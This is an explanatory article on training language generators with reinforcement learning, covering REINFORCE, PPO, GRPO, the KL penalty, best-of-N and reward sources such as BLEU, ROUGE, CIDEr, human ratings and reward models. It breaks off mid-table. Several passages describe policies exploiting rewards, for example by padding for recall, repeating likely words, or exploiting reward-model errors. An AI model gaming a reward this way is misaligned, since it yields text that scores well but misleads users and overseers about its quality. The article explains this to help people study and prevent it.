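# Reinforcement learning for language generation: rewards from automatic metrics and from human feedback

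## How reinforcement learning trains a text generator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes attempts, receives a number called a reward for each one, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more frequent. In language generation, an attempt is a piece of text, such as a translation, a summary, an image caption or a conversational reply, and the reward measures how good the finished text is.

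The reward can come from a formula or from people who judge the outputs. BLEU, the traditional measure for translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, are formulas that count the words and short phrases an output shares with a reference text, a good answer usually written by a person. When people judge the outputs, a second neural network usually learns to predict their judgements and supplies the reward. This second approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. It is now one of several methods used to make a raw language model useful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this training into supervised training on instructions, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

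### Predicting the next token

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the input and everything it has written so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which held around 10,000 entries in many systems of 2015 and 32,000 in Meta's LLaMA models. A rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and beam search carries several partial texts forward at once. The new token joins the text, and the process repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole output y for an input x is therefore a product:

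p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

These probabilities depend on the model's parameters (written θ in formulas), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Supervised training changes θ by imitation. It takes a reference text w, gives the model the correct words up to some position, and checks how much probability the model puts on the correct next word. The loss to reduce is

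L = −[log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + log p(w₃ | x, w₁, w₂) + …]

and it shrinks as the reference words become more probable. Calculus supplies the gradient of the loss: for every parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly. Training takes a small step downhill, then repeats with the next batch of texts. The literature also calls this maximum likelihood or cross-entropy training.

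In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) criticized this procedure on two grounds. The first was exposure bias, the mismatch between training, where the model always continues from correct text, and use, where it continues from its own. If its own text contains a mistake, the model faces a context unlike anything in its training, so further mistakes become more likely and accumulate. The second was that the loss is computed on single words, while quality depends on the whole text. If a translation opens with a different but equally good word from the reference, the loss doesn't account for the finished sentence being right. In a twenty-word sentence, a missing "not" counts as just one word, even when its absence reverses the meaning.

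One remedy for exposure bias is to feed the model some of its own words during training while keeping the reference as the target, but this can teach the model new errors. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The target for the fifth word is still "walk", so training teaches the model to write "walk" twice. A better method has to score the text that the model wrote.

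### Words as actions

In reinforcement learning, a state describes the program's situation, and an action is what the program does in that situation. When the program generates text, the state is the input together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). The policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, is the language model.

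The reward normally arrives once, at the end of the text, because half a sentence is hard for a metric or a person to judge. A text of thirty tokens therefore involves thirty decisions but only one reward, which the basic method assigns to every decision, good or bad. The reward can also be divided, for instance by crediting each token with the change in BLEU that it brings. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) tried this in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* and found almost no difference.

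The quantity to raise is the expected reward, the average over everything the model might write:

J(θ) = Σ p(y | x) r(y), summed over all possible outputs y

To increase J, training needs its gradient, but the reward looks like an obstacle to computing it. Calculus needs the reward to change smoothly, and BLEU doesn't, because it counts matches. A tiny change in one parameter either leaves the output's words and BLEU score unchanged, or changes a word and makes the score jump. A person's rating is an even greater obstacle because it has no formula.

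REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by differentiating the probabilities and leaving the reward alone. For any particular text, r(y) is a fixed number. Only p(y | x) depends on θ, so (writing ∇ for "gradient of")

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y | x)

Nobody can compute this sum directly. With 10,000 words and 20 positions it has 10⁸⁰ terms. But the derivative of log p is ∇p divided by p, which means that ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this, a step known as the log-derivative trick, gives

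∇J = Σ p(y | x) r(y) ∇log p(y | x)

Each term now carries the weight p(y | x), so the sum is an average over the texts that the model would write, and a few samples are enough to estimate it. The model writes a text, the text receives a reward, and the training program computes ∇log p(y | x) exactly as supervised training does for a reference text. The program then multiplies this gradient by the reward and moves the model's parameters in the resulting direction. It never differentiates the reward function r. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) note in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* that the same update therefore works for BLEU and for human feedback.

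Ranzato and colleagues pointed out that the update at each word is nearly the same as in supervised training, except that the sampled word replaces the reference word and the reward multiplies the update. This largely answers both complaints about supervised training, because the model now practises on its own words and the reward measures the whole text.

### A worked example

Suppose only three outputs are possible, A, B and C. The model gives each a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Raising one logit makes that output more probable and the others less probable. In this setting, the REINFORCE formula for the gradient of the expected reward J with respect to an output's logit simplifies to p × (r − J), where p is the output's probability and r is its reward. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and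 0.1 and rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, then J = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36.

| Output | Probability | Reward | Reward minus 0.36 | Gradient on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.16 | −0.096 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.042 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.054 |

Adding these gradients to the logits once moves the probabilities to about 0.566, 0.325 and 0.110, and the expected reward rises from 0.36 to 0.374. C's probability increases by only about 0.01. Its reward exceeds the average by almost four times as much as B's does, but its gradient is only slightly larger because the model produces C one time in ten. An output with a perfect reward of 1 and a probability of one in a thousand would receive a gradient of about 0.0006. REINFORCE can strengthen only outputs that the policy already produces occasionally, and this limitation affects many of the algorithms and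 experiments discussed below.

### Baselines

The table shows the exact gradient. Real training estimates it from samples, often just one, and an estimate from a single sample can point the wrong way. The model in the example writes A, the worst output, six times out of ten. Because A's reward of 0.2 is positive, plain REINFORCE then makes A more probable, with an estimated gradient of +0.08 on its logit. The average gradient is −0.096 only because samples of B and C, though rarer, lower A's logit by larger amounts.

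To reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, training usually subtracts a baseline b, an expected reward, from the actual reward. The multiplier becomes r − b, so outputs that score below the baseline become less probable. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) proves that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the extra term is b times the gradient of the sum of all probabilities, which is zero since that sum is always 1. The proof holds for any b that does not depend on the sampled output. With b = 0.36, a sample of A yields a gradient of −0.064 on A's own logit instead of +0.08, and the variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, drops from 0.159 to 0.032.

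The simplest baseline is a running average of past rewards. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small predictor that estimated the reward from the model's internal state. Rennie and colleagues used the reward of the model's own greedy output for the same input, which avoids training a second network. In the example, the greedy output is A. Sampling A then changes nothing, while sampling B counts as +0.3 and sampling C as +0.7, so only texts that score higher than the greedy output become more likely.

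The practical benefit of a baseline is less certain than the algebra suggests. Wu and colleagues added a learned baseline to three translation systems and saw no benefit. They suspected that their models already concentrated probability on a few similar translations, which would make one sample representative enough. Kiegeland and Kreutzer found that an average-reward baseline helped a little on familiar text and much more when they adapted a translation model to unfamiliar subject matter. The two findings are compatible if a baseline removes little noise from a confident model's training and much more from an uncertain one's, though neither experiment tested this directly.

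### Minimum risk training

Another way to reduce noise is to draw many outputs for the same input and compare them with each other. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought an older technique of this kind to neural translation. "Risk" means expected loss, and if the loss is minus the BLEU score, minimising risk is the same as maximising expected reward. For each source sentence the method samples up to 100 translations, adds the reference, removes duplicates, and treats this set S as though it were the whole space of outputs:

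Q(y) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, summed over the outputs y′ in S

Training then raises the average reward under Q. The exponent α controls how sharply Q favours outputs that already have high probability under the model. In an illustration by Shen and colleagues, three candidate translations have rewards of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected reward of 0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises the expected reward to 0.83.

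If the set contained A, B and C and α were 1, this procedure would compute exactly the gradients in the table above. Real sets leave out nearly every possible text, so the estimate is biased. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that this bias has not hindered the method's practical success. They also observe that the renormalisation has much the same effect as a baseline, because raising the probability of one output in the set lowers the total left for the others. The method needs many rewards per input, which BLEU can provide quickly but which take a lot of time to collect from people.

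### Starting from a supervised model

A model with random parameters writes random words, which receive almost no reward, so REINFORCE has no good outputs to make more likely. Ranzato and colleagues reported that they never got it to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. Supervised training narrows the search. By their figures, an untrained model is effectively choosing among about 10,000 words at each step, and a good trained one among about 50.

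Their own method, MIXER, made the transition gradual. After a period of purely supervised training, it kept the supervised loss for most of each sentence and applied REINFORCE only to the last two or three words. It then extended REINFORCE backwards a few words at a time until it covered the whole sentence. Later work mostly dropped this gradual schedule but still did supervised training before reinforcement learning.

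Many systems also keep some supervised loss throughout. In terms of quantities to maximise, the combined objective is

λ × (log-probability of the reference text) + (1 − λ) × (expected reward)

with a weight λ between 0 and 1. The first part keeps pulling the model towards human-written text while the second follows a noisy signal. Wu and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 0.9 and got their best translations with 0.3 on the supervised part. Mixing complicates the interpretation of results, since a gain from such a system need not come from the reward alone.

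### PPO and GRPO

Plain REINFORCE uses each sample for one update and then discards it. Generating text is slow, so taking several steps on the same batch would save time. But the samples came from the policy before the first step, and they represent the current policy less well with each further step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) observed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps of this kind often lead to destructively large changes to the policy. Their algorithm, PPO, became the standard optimiser for RLHF.

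PPO looks at the ratio ρ between the probability that the current policy gives an action and the probability that the sampling policy gave it. It also needs the advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, which plays the part of r − b. For each token it maximises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding increases once the probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, it stops rewarding decreases below 0.08. The minimum matters when an earlier step has moved the probability the wrong way: the clipping then does not apply, and the full corrective gradient remains. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman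 and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

Clipping removes the incentive to change the policy further, but the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that it does not impose a hard limit. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update for one token can move another token's probability outside its clipping range.

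To estimate the advantage, PPO trains a critic, a second network that predicts the reward to come from a partly written text. The critic is typically as big as the policy, so for a large language model it adds greatly to the memory and computation needed. GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how it samples a group of outputs for each input and uses the group's rewards to set the baseline. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO then uses this advantage in PPO's clipped objective. Suppose the model from the worked example draws A, A, B and C. The mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages are −0.87 for each A, 0.17 for B and 1.57 for C.

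Comparing outputs within a group resembles minimum risk training. When every output in the group earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and the policy gets no training signal from that group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) deals with this by keeping a buffer of samples with nonzero advantages and updating the model only when the buffer is full. The problem is especially serious when the reward only marks an output as right or wrong, because ties are less common with rewards that can take many values, such as BLEU or the output of a reward model.

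### The KL penalty

PPO's clipping compares the policy with itself a moment earlier. Many small permitted steps can still add up to a long journey, and at the end of it the policy may produce strange text that happens to score well. RLHF therefore usually adds a second restraint, which compares the policy with the model from which training began. In the form that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used, the reward r(y) gives way to

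R(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

Here π is the current policy, π_start is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has made an output four times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the output's reward falls by 0.139. An output that has become less probable receives a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. Since log-probabilities add up over tokens, current implementations commonly apply the penalty at each token and add the reward at the end of the text, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

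Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the term. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In their experiments on writing style, it also had to keep the text coherent, because the raters judged only style. With a fixed β, training runs that differed only in their random seed could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so for some experiments the researchers continually adjusted β to hold the distance near a chosen target.

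The penalty also determines where training would end up if it ran to perfection. Chaudhari and colleagues state the result:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_start(y | x) · exp( r(y) / β )

A β of 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.26, while a β of 0.1 gives them about 0.005, 0.05 and 0.94. If C's reward of 0.9 is a scoring error and its true quality is 0.1, the starting model has an average true quality of 0.28. Perfect training with β = 0.5 barely changes that average. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.12 while the measured reward rises to 0.88. A large β therefore limits both the damage from a bad reward and the benefit from a good one.

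### Best-of-N

A reward can also improve the output without training. Best-of-N draws N outputs from an unchanged model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. With N = 4, the model in the example returns C about 34% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.60, against 0.36 for a single draw. With N = 16, it returns C about 81% of the time. Each answer requires N generations, whereas a trained policy needs only one, but there are no gradients to estimate and no training run that can become unstable. Best-of-N is therefore a useful comparison for separating the quality of a reward from the difficulties of optimising it. It does not protect against a faulty reward, because if C's high score is a mistake, increasing N still returns C more often.

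## How a text is turned into a reward

The policy-gradient update is the same for every source of reward. But training makes the policy produce high-scoring texts more often, whether or not they are good, so what it learns depends heavily on the source.

A short example shows how BLEU, ROUGE and other overlap metrics differ. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". The first candidate has the wrong verb form but the right meaning. The second reverses who killed whom.

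### BLEU

Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002 as a way to evaluate translation systems without paying people to read every output. The metric works on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4 it calculates a precision:

pₙ = (n-grams in the output that match the reference) / (all n-grams in the output)

"Police kill the gunman" has four 1-grams, and three of them ("police", "the" and "gunman") match, so p₁ = 3/4. Only one of its three 2-grams, "the gunman", matches, so p₂ = 1/3. Its two 3-grams and its single 4-gram do not match.

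BLEU clips its counts, so an n-gram can match no more often than it occurs in the reference. If there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them. Without clipping, an output could get perfect precision by repeating a common word. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat", an output consisting of "the" seven times has a precision of 7/7 without clipping and 2/7 with it, because "the" occurs twice in the reference.

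Precision also favours short outputs, which offer fewer chances to be wrong. "The gunman" contains nothing that is missing from the police reference. BLEU deals with this through a brevity penalty, which depends on the output's length c and the reference's length r:

BP = min( 1, e^(1 − r/c) )

For "the gunman" it is e^(1 − 4/2), or 0.37. An output longer than the reference has no penalty of this kind, since its surplus words already lower its precision. The complete formula is

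BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the four precisions. It is high only when all four are high, so an output needs to use the right words and combine them as the reference does.

### Scoring a single sentence

BLEU was designed to score a whole test set. The standard calculation adds up the matches and totals across all sentences before dividing them to get the precisions and taking the geometric mean. Suppose a test set has just two translations, "police kill the gunman" and a ten-word sentence that is identical to its reference. The pooled precisions are 13/14, 10/12, 8/10 and 7/8, and the BLEU score is 0.86. If the translations are scored separately, the second gets 1 and the first gets 0, because a single precision of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

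Reinforcement learning needs a separate score for each output. If a batch of outputs shares one score, there is no way to identify which of them deserved it, and *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) describes such a reward as a weak, averaged signal. But the zeros are a serious problem, because "Police killed a gunman" is almost perfect but has no matching 3-gram, so it scores 0, the same as a string of unrelated words. When every sample for an input scores zero, REINFORCE and GRPO have no output to reinforce.

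The brevity penalty also has a different effect when translations are scored individually. Across a test set, if one translation is two words too short and another is two words too long, the length errors cancel out. Scored alone, the short one is penalized, and the long one's extra words do not offset the penalty.

The zeros are usually fixed by smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small positive ones. Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven versions in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. One version adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for n-grams of two or more words. This gives "Police kill the gunman" precisions of 3/4, 2/4, 1/3 and 1/2. Their product is 1/16, so the score is 0.5. "The gunman kill police" has the same counts, so it gets the same score. Another method, from the official scoring program of NIST, the US standards institute,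 counts the shortest n-gram length without a match as half a match and the next as a quarter, which gives both candidates 0.35. Replacing each zero count with 0.1 gives them 0.19.

Add-one smoothing favours short sentences. If no 4-gram matches the reference, a four-word output, which has only one 4-gram, gets a 4-gram precision of 1/2, while a twenty-word output, which has seventeen, gets 1/18. To fill in zeros, one of Chen and Cherry's methods gives shorter outputs smaller substitute counts, and another averages the number of matches at each n-gram length with the numbers at neighbouring lengths. The two combined gave the best agreement with human judgements of single sentences, although it was still low (a rank correlation of 0.24 for translation into English, against 0.17 without smoothing).

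The choice of smoothing mattered less for training than these differences might suggest. Chen and Cherry also tuned phrase-based translation systems, the main type before neural networks, to maximise expected sentence-level BLEU. Among systems with few adjustable weights, those tuned with any of the seven smoothing methods, or with no smoothing, scored within 0.3 points of each other on every test set, on BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100. But the tuning used 100 candidate translations per sentence, and a neural policy that learns from one or a few samples probably depends more on each score.

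Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google’s Neural Machine Translation System*, dropped the geometric mean altogether. Their score, GLEU, puts all n-grams of one to four words into a single pool and calculates two ratios. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains. GLEU is the smaller of the two:

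GLEU = min( matches / n-grams in the output, matches / n-grams in the reference )

A four-word sentence has 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 n-grams. Each of the two candidates matches three single words and one pair, so both score 0.4. Missing 3-grams and 4-grams now lower the score without reducing it to zero. Taking the smaller of precision and recall also discourages both dropping words and adding extra ones. "The gunman" has perfect precision but a recall of only 3/10, so it scores 0.3. "Police killed the gunman on Tuesday evening" has perfect recall, but only 10 of its 22 n-grams match, so it scores 0.45.

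Sentence-level BLEU is still used as a reward, partly because it is quick to compute. Filipek needed it for training language models with a memory component. Scoring 256 texts of 1,024 tokens each took 0.764 seconds with a standard program on an ordinary processor and 0.019 seconds with a new version for graphics processors. The faster version compares tokens instead of words, so its scores depend on how the model splits words. If a model splits "killed" into "kill" and "ed", all four words of "police kill the gunman" match the reference "police killed the gunman". Such scores can guide training, but they are not comparable between models with different tokenisers.

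### ROUGE

BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the output, which suits summaries because a summary has to cover the important content. Lin wanted a substitute for human evaluation, which would have taken more than 3,000 hours for a large summarisation competition even if the judges answered only a few simple questions. The basic version is

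ROUGE-N = (matching n-grams) / (all n-grams in the reference)

Both candidates contain three of the reference's four words, so ROUGE-1 is 3/4 for each. Both contain one of the reference's three pairs of adjacent words, so ROUGE-2 is 1/3 for each. If there are several references, a candidate's score is the highest it gets against any of them.

ROUGE-N measures recall, so extra text does not lower the score. This did little harm in the competitions Lin designed the metric for, where systems wrote summaries of a set length, such as 100 words. In training without a length limit, a policy could raise its recall by copying more of the article. Researchers who use ROUGE as a reward therefore commonly combine recall with precision.

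ROUGE-L takes account of word order. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m words and the output has n, then

R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

where β sets the importance of recall relative to precision. With β = 1 they count equally. "Police kill the gunman" shares "police … the gunman" with the reference, a subsequence of three words, and scores 3/4. "The gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman" and scores 2/4. Of the metrics so far, ROUGE-L is the only one that separates the two candidates.

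For a multi-sentence summary, Lin's program compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the output and counts the reference words that occur in at least one of the common subsequences. The program also includes ROUGE-S, which counts pairs of words that appear in the same order as in the reference, with any gap between them. ROUGE-S separates the candidates even more clearly, with scores of 0.50 for the first and 0.17 for the second.

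Three more outputs show that handling word order better solves only part of the problem. The table uses β = 1 for ROUGE-L and add-one smoothing for BLEU.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | GLEU | Smoothed BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| the gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| the gunman police killed | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
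| the gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| officers shot the attacker dead | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Another of Lin's examples, "the gunman police killed", describes the right event, but ROUGE-L can count either "the gunman" or "police killed", not both, so this output scores no better than the reversed sentences. "The gunman killed police" is grammatical but false, and it scores higher than "police kill the gunman" on ROUGE-1, GLEU and smoothed BLEU because it contains the exact word "killed". The last output is the best English of the five but has the lowest score in every column.

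If a metric's errors fall on good and bad outputs alike, they mostly add noise to the gradient, which averaging over many sentences reduces. Errors that consistently favour one kind of text are more harmful because they push the policy in the same direction every time. For example, low scores for correct paraphrases train the policy to copy the reference writers' wording as well as their meaning.

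### CIDEr

The paraphrase problem is extreme for image captions, since people describe the same picture in very different ways. Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, showed a photograph of a cow whose captions ranged from "A cow is standing in a field" to "This horned creature is getting his picture taken". They designed CIDEr to measure how close a caption comes to the consensus of such descriptions. It compares the caption with every reference and averages the results, so matching one unusual reference is not enough for a high score.

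CIDEr also gives more weight to informative words. It turns each text into a list of numbers, one for every n-gram, where the number for an n-gram ω is

weight(ω) = (share of the text's n-grams that are ω) × log( number of images / number of images whose references contain ω )

An n-gram that occurs in the references for every image has a weight of zero, while a rare one has a high weight. The score for n-grams of length n is the average cosine similarity between the output's list g(y) and the list g(s) for each of the m references:

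CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σ [ g(y) · g(s) / ( |g(y)| |g(s)| ) ], summed over the references s

The cosine is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. CIDEr is the average of CIDEr₁ to CIDEr₄.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 images. "A" and "with" occur in the references for all of them, "dog" and "cat" for 100 each, and "frisbee" and "bone" for 10 each. With logarithms to base 10, the rarity factors are 0 for "a" and "with", 1 for the two animals and 2 for the two objects. If the only reference for an image is "a dog with a frisbee", the outputs "a dog with a bone" and "a cat with a frisbee" each share four of its five words, so both have a 1-gram precision of 0.8 under BLEU. CIDEr₁ is (1 × 1)/5 = 0.2 for the first and (2 × 2)/5 = 0.8 for the second. The weighting favors the output with the more distinctive word, "frisbee", but rarity is not the same as importance,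 and mistaking a dog for a cat is also a significant error.

CIDEr averages over references, so it needs many of them to work well. Vedantam and colleagues collected 50 captions per image for their tests, whereas the popular training datasets had at most five. CIDEr matched people's judgements of consensus more closely than BLEU or ROUGE did. Like them, it compares a caption only with the references, not with the image. Mentioning something that is visible in the image but absent from the references therefore lowers the score just as inventing something would.

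Vedantam and colleagues foresaw that developers would optimise for their metric and that some outputs would score well while reading badly. In the frisbee example, the words "dog frisbee" get a perfect CIDEr₁ of 1, and only the missing longer n-grams bring the overall score down to 0.25. The researchers also found that repeating words that were very likely to be right could raise the score of a long sentence. They therefore published a second version, CIDEr-D, which clips the counts as BLEU does and no longer treats "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" as the same word, so wrong word forms lower the score. It also multiplies each comparison by a length penalty, e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length between output and reference. A difference of three words reduces the score by 12%, and a difference of twelve reduces it by 86%. CIDEr-D then multiplies the result by 10 to put it on a scale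 similar to that of other metrics.

The original formula has survived unchanged. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it to evaluate descriptions of traffic scenes.

### Forms of human feedback

Overlap metrics measure how closely a text resembles what people write. Vedantam and colleagues pointed out that the caption most similar to a typical human description is often not the one people judge best. With human feedback, people judge the text directly, and their judgements can take several forms.

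Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, illustrate forms of human feedback with a Portuguese sentence meaning "The best food in the world is Portuguese" and the faulty translation "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A rater might give the translation a score of 0.7. A professional using a detailed error scheme would mark "worst" as a major accuracy error and "are" as a minor fluency error. An editor would change "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is". The score is the easiest to use as a reward, but it doesn't show that one of the two errors reverses the meaning.

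A rating can be a choice between good and bad, a score of one to five stars, or a position on a continuous scale. Each rating is already a number. But reducing a text to one number can be a poorly defined task, and raters may interpret the scale differently, so one may give three stars where another gives four. Ratings are also too coarse to separate outputs of similar quality.

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs for the same input and chooses the better one. Raters don't need a shared scale, so a harsh judge and a lenient one can give the same answer. Raters can also rank a longer list, and a ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons. Fernandes and colleagues report that rankings tend to be easier to collect than scores. However, a comparison does not show how large the difference is, or whether either output is acceptable.

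People also give feedback without meaning to. They click on a result or ignore it, rephrase a question, vote for an answer on a website, or react to a chatbot with thanks or irritation. This feedback is plentiful and needs no paid labellers, but it is noisier than an explicit judgement. For example, a person may leave a conversation because the answer solved the problem or because it was useless. Developers also usually cannot control who provides the feedback or how much they know.

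Written comments and corrections contain more detail than any of these. Counting the edits can turn a correction into a number, but a comment such as "misses the ethical concerns" has no obvious numerical value. Developers more often use comments to produce improved texts, which serve as examples for supervised training.

None of these forms guarantees a reliable judgement. Fernandes and colleagues cite an evaluation of translation systems in which crowdworkers and professional translators ranked the systems completely differently. Some disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, for instance about which statements are offensive, and more careful instructions will not remove it.

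### Direct judgements and reward models

A human rating can be used directly as the reward. If the policy writes a translation and a person gives it four stars out of five, the training program multiplies the gradient by 0.8, or by 0.8 minus a baseline. No reward model is used to predict the rating, so the policy has no prediction error to exploit. But the rating applies only to the text that the person read. If the policy's next attempt differs by even one word, it needs a new rating, because that word could change the meaning, as "best" in place of "worst" would.

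A modest training run of 1,000 updates with 64 outputs each needs 64,000 judgements. At 30 seconds per judgement, that would take a person more than 530 hours, and the training program would have to wait for the judgements before each update. Developers can instead collect judgements first and train on those, but they would be judgements of an earlier policy's outputs.

A reward model allows the same amount of human effort to score many more outputs. It is a neural network that takes an input x and an output y and returns a number r(x, y). Developers usually start from the language model they want to improve, or a smaller model from the same family, and replace its final layer, which predicts tokens, with one that produces a single score. They then train the network on a fixed collection of human judgements, often of outputs from an earlier version of the policy. If the judgements are ratings,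 the loss can be the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating.

Once trained, the reward model can score any output by running the network once. This makes it practical to give PPO thousands of rewards per hour or to choose among hundreds of candidates in best-of-N. But the reward is now a prediction based on patterns in the training data, so the model may miss a new kind of mistake that a person could notice. Its score is least trustworthy for texts unlike the ones that people judged, which is one reason for the KL penalty.

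### Learning a score from comparisons

Comparisons contain no scores, so the reward model has to find scores that would explain people's choices. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any gap into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. For each comparison in the data, training reduces the loss

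−log σ( r_preferred − r_other )

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the summary that the rater preferred and 1.0 to the other. The gap of 1.0 gives the rater's choice a predicted probability of 73%, so the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the rater had chosen the other summary, the gap would be −1.0, the predicted probability of that choice would be 27%, and the loss would be 1.31. Training raises the preferred summary's reward and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the rejected summary. That probability is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so confident mistakes cause the largest updates.

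The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two outputs. Adding 5 to the reward of every output leaves all predictions unchanged, so a reward of 2.0 has no meaning on its own. This is not a problem for policy training, because a baseline removes any constant shared by all outputs for an input. The size of the differences does matter, since doubling every reward while keeping β fixed has the same effect on the final policy as halving the KL penalty.

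The reward gap between two outputs measures how consistently people prefer one to the other, not how much better they think it is. If 73% of raters prefer summary A, the gap that fits best is 1.0, whether they find A slightly clearer or far better. If every rater prefers A because the other summary has an obvious spelling mistake, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A small but obvious flaw can therefore lower the reward more than a serious error that half the raters overlook.

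A single score also combines the preferences of people who disagree. If 60% of people prefer a short answer and 40% a long one, the best-fitting reward gap is about 0.4 in favour of the short answer. A policy that maximises this reward gives short answers to everyone. The KL penalty can make this less extreme, but neither the gap nor the penalty contains information about which users wanted the longer answer.

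### Learned metrics

Learned metrics fall between overlap metrics and reward models. COMET and BLEURT, two well-known examples for translation, are neural networks trained to predict human quality ratings. Researchers created them to evaluate finished systems, as BLEU had done. Fernandes and colleagues note that these metrics were not intended for improving a generator, though other researchers later used some of them that way.

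A learned metric and a reward model can be mathematically identical, but they differ in purpose and data. A reward model typically learns from judgements of outputs from the policy it will train, and it takes only the input and the output. Learned metrics are typically trained on ratings of translations by many systems, and the standard versions of COMET and BLEURT also require a reference translation. Annual evaluation campaigns have already collected many translation ratings, so a developer can use an existing metric as a reward without hiring labellers.

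Because the network learned from judgements rather than a rule about identical words, it can give a high score to "officers shot the attacker dead" when the reference is "police killed the gunman". Learned metrics agree with human ratings much better than BLEU and ROUGE do, but they also make errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

### The sources compared

| Source of the reward | What it needs | Cost per score | What the score can reflect | Known blind spots |
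|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU and GLEU | Reference texts | Milliseconds or less | Shared words and phrases, length | Correct paraphrases; reversed meanings; the seriousness of an error |
| ROUGE | Reference texts, usually summaries | Very low, as it also only counts words | Coverage of the reference's wording; word order in ROUGE-L | Paraphrases; false statements made from the right words; padding, if only recall counts |
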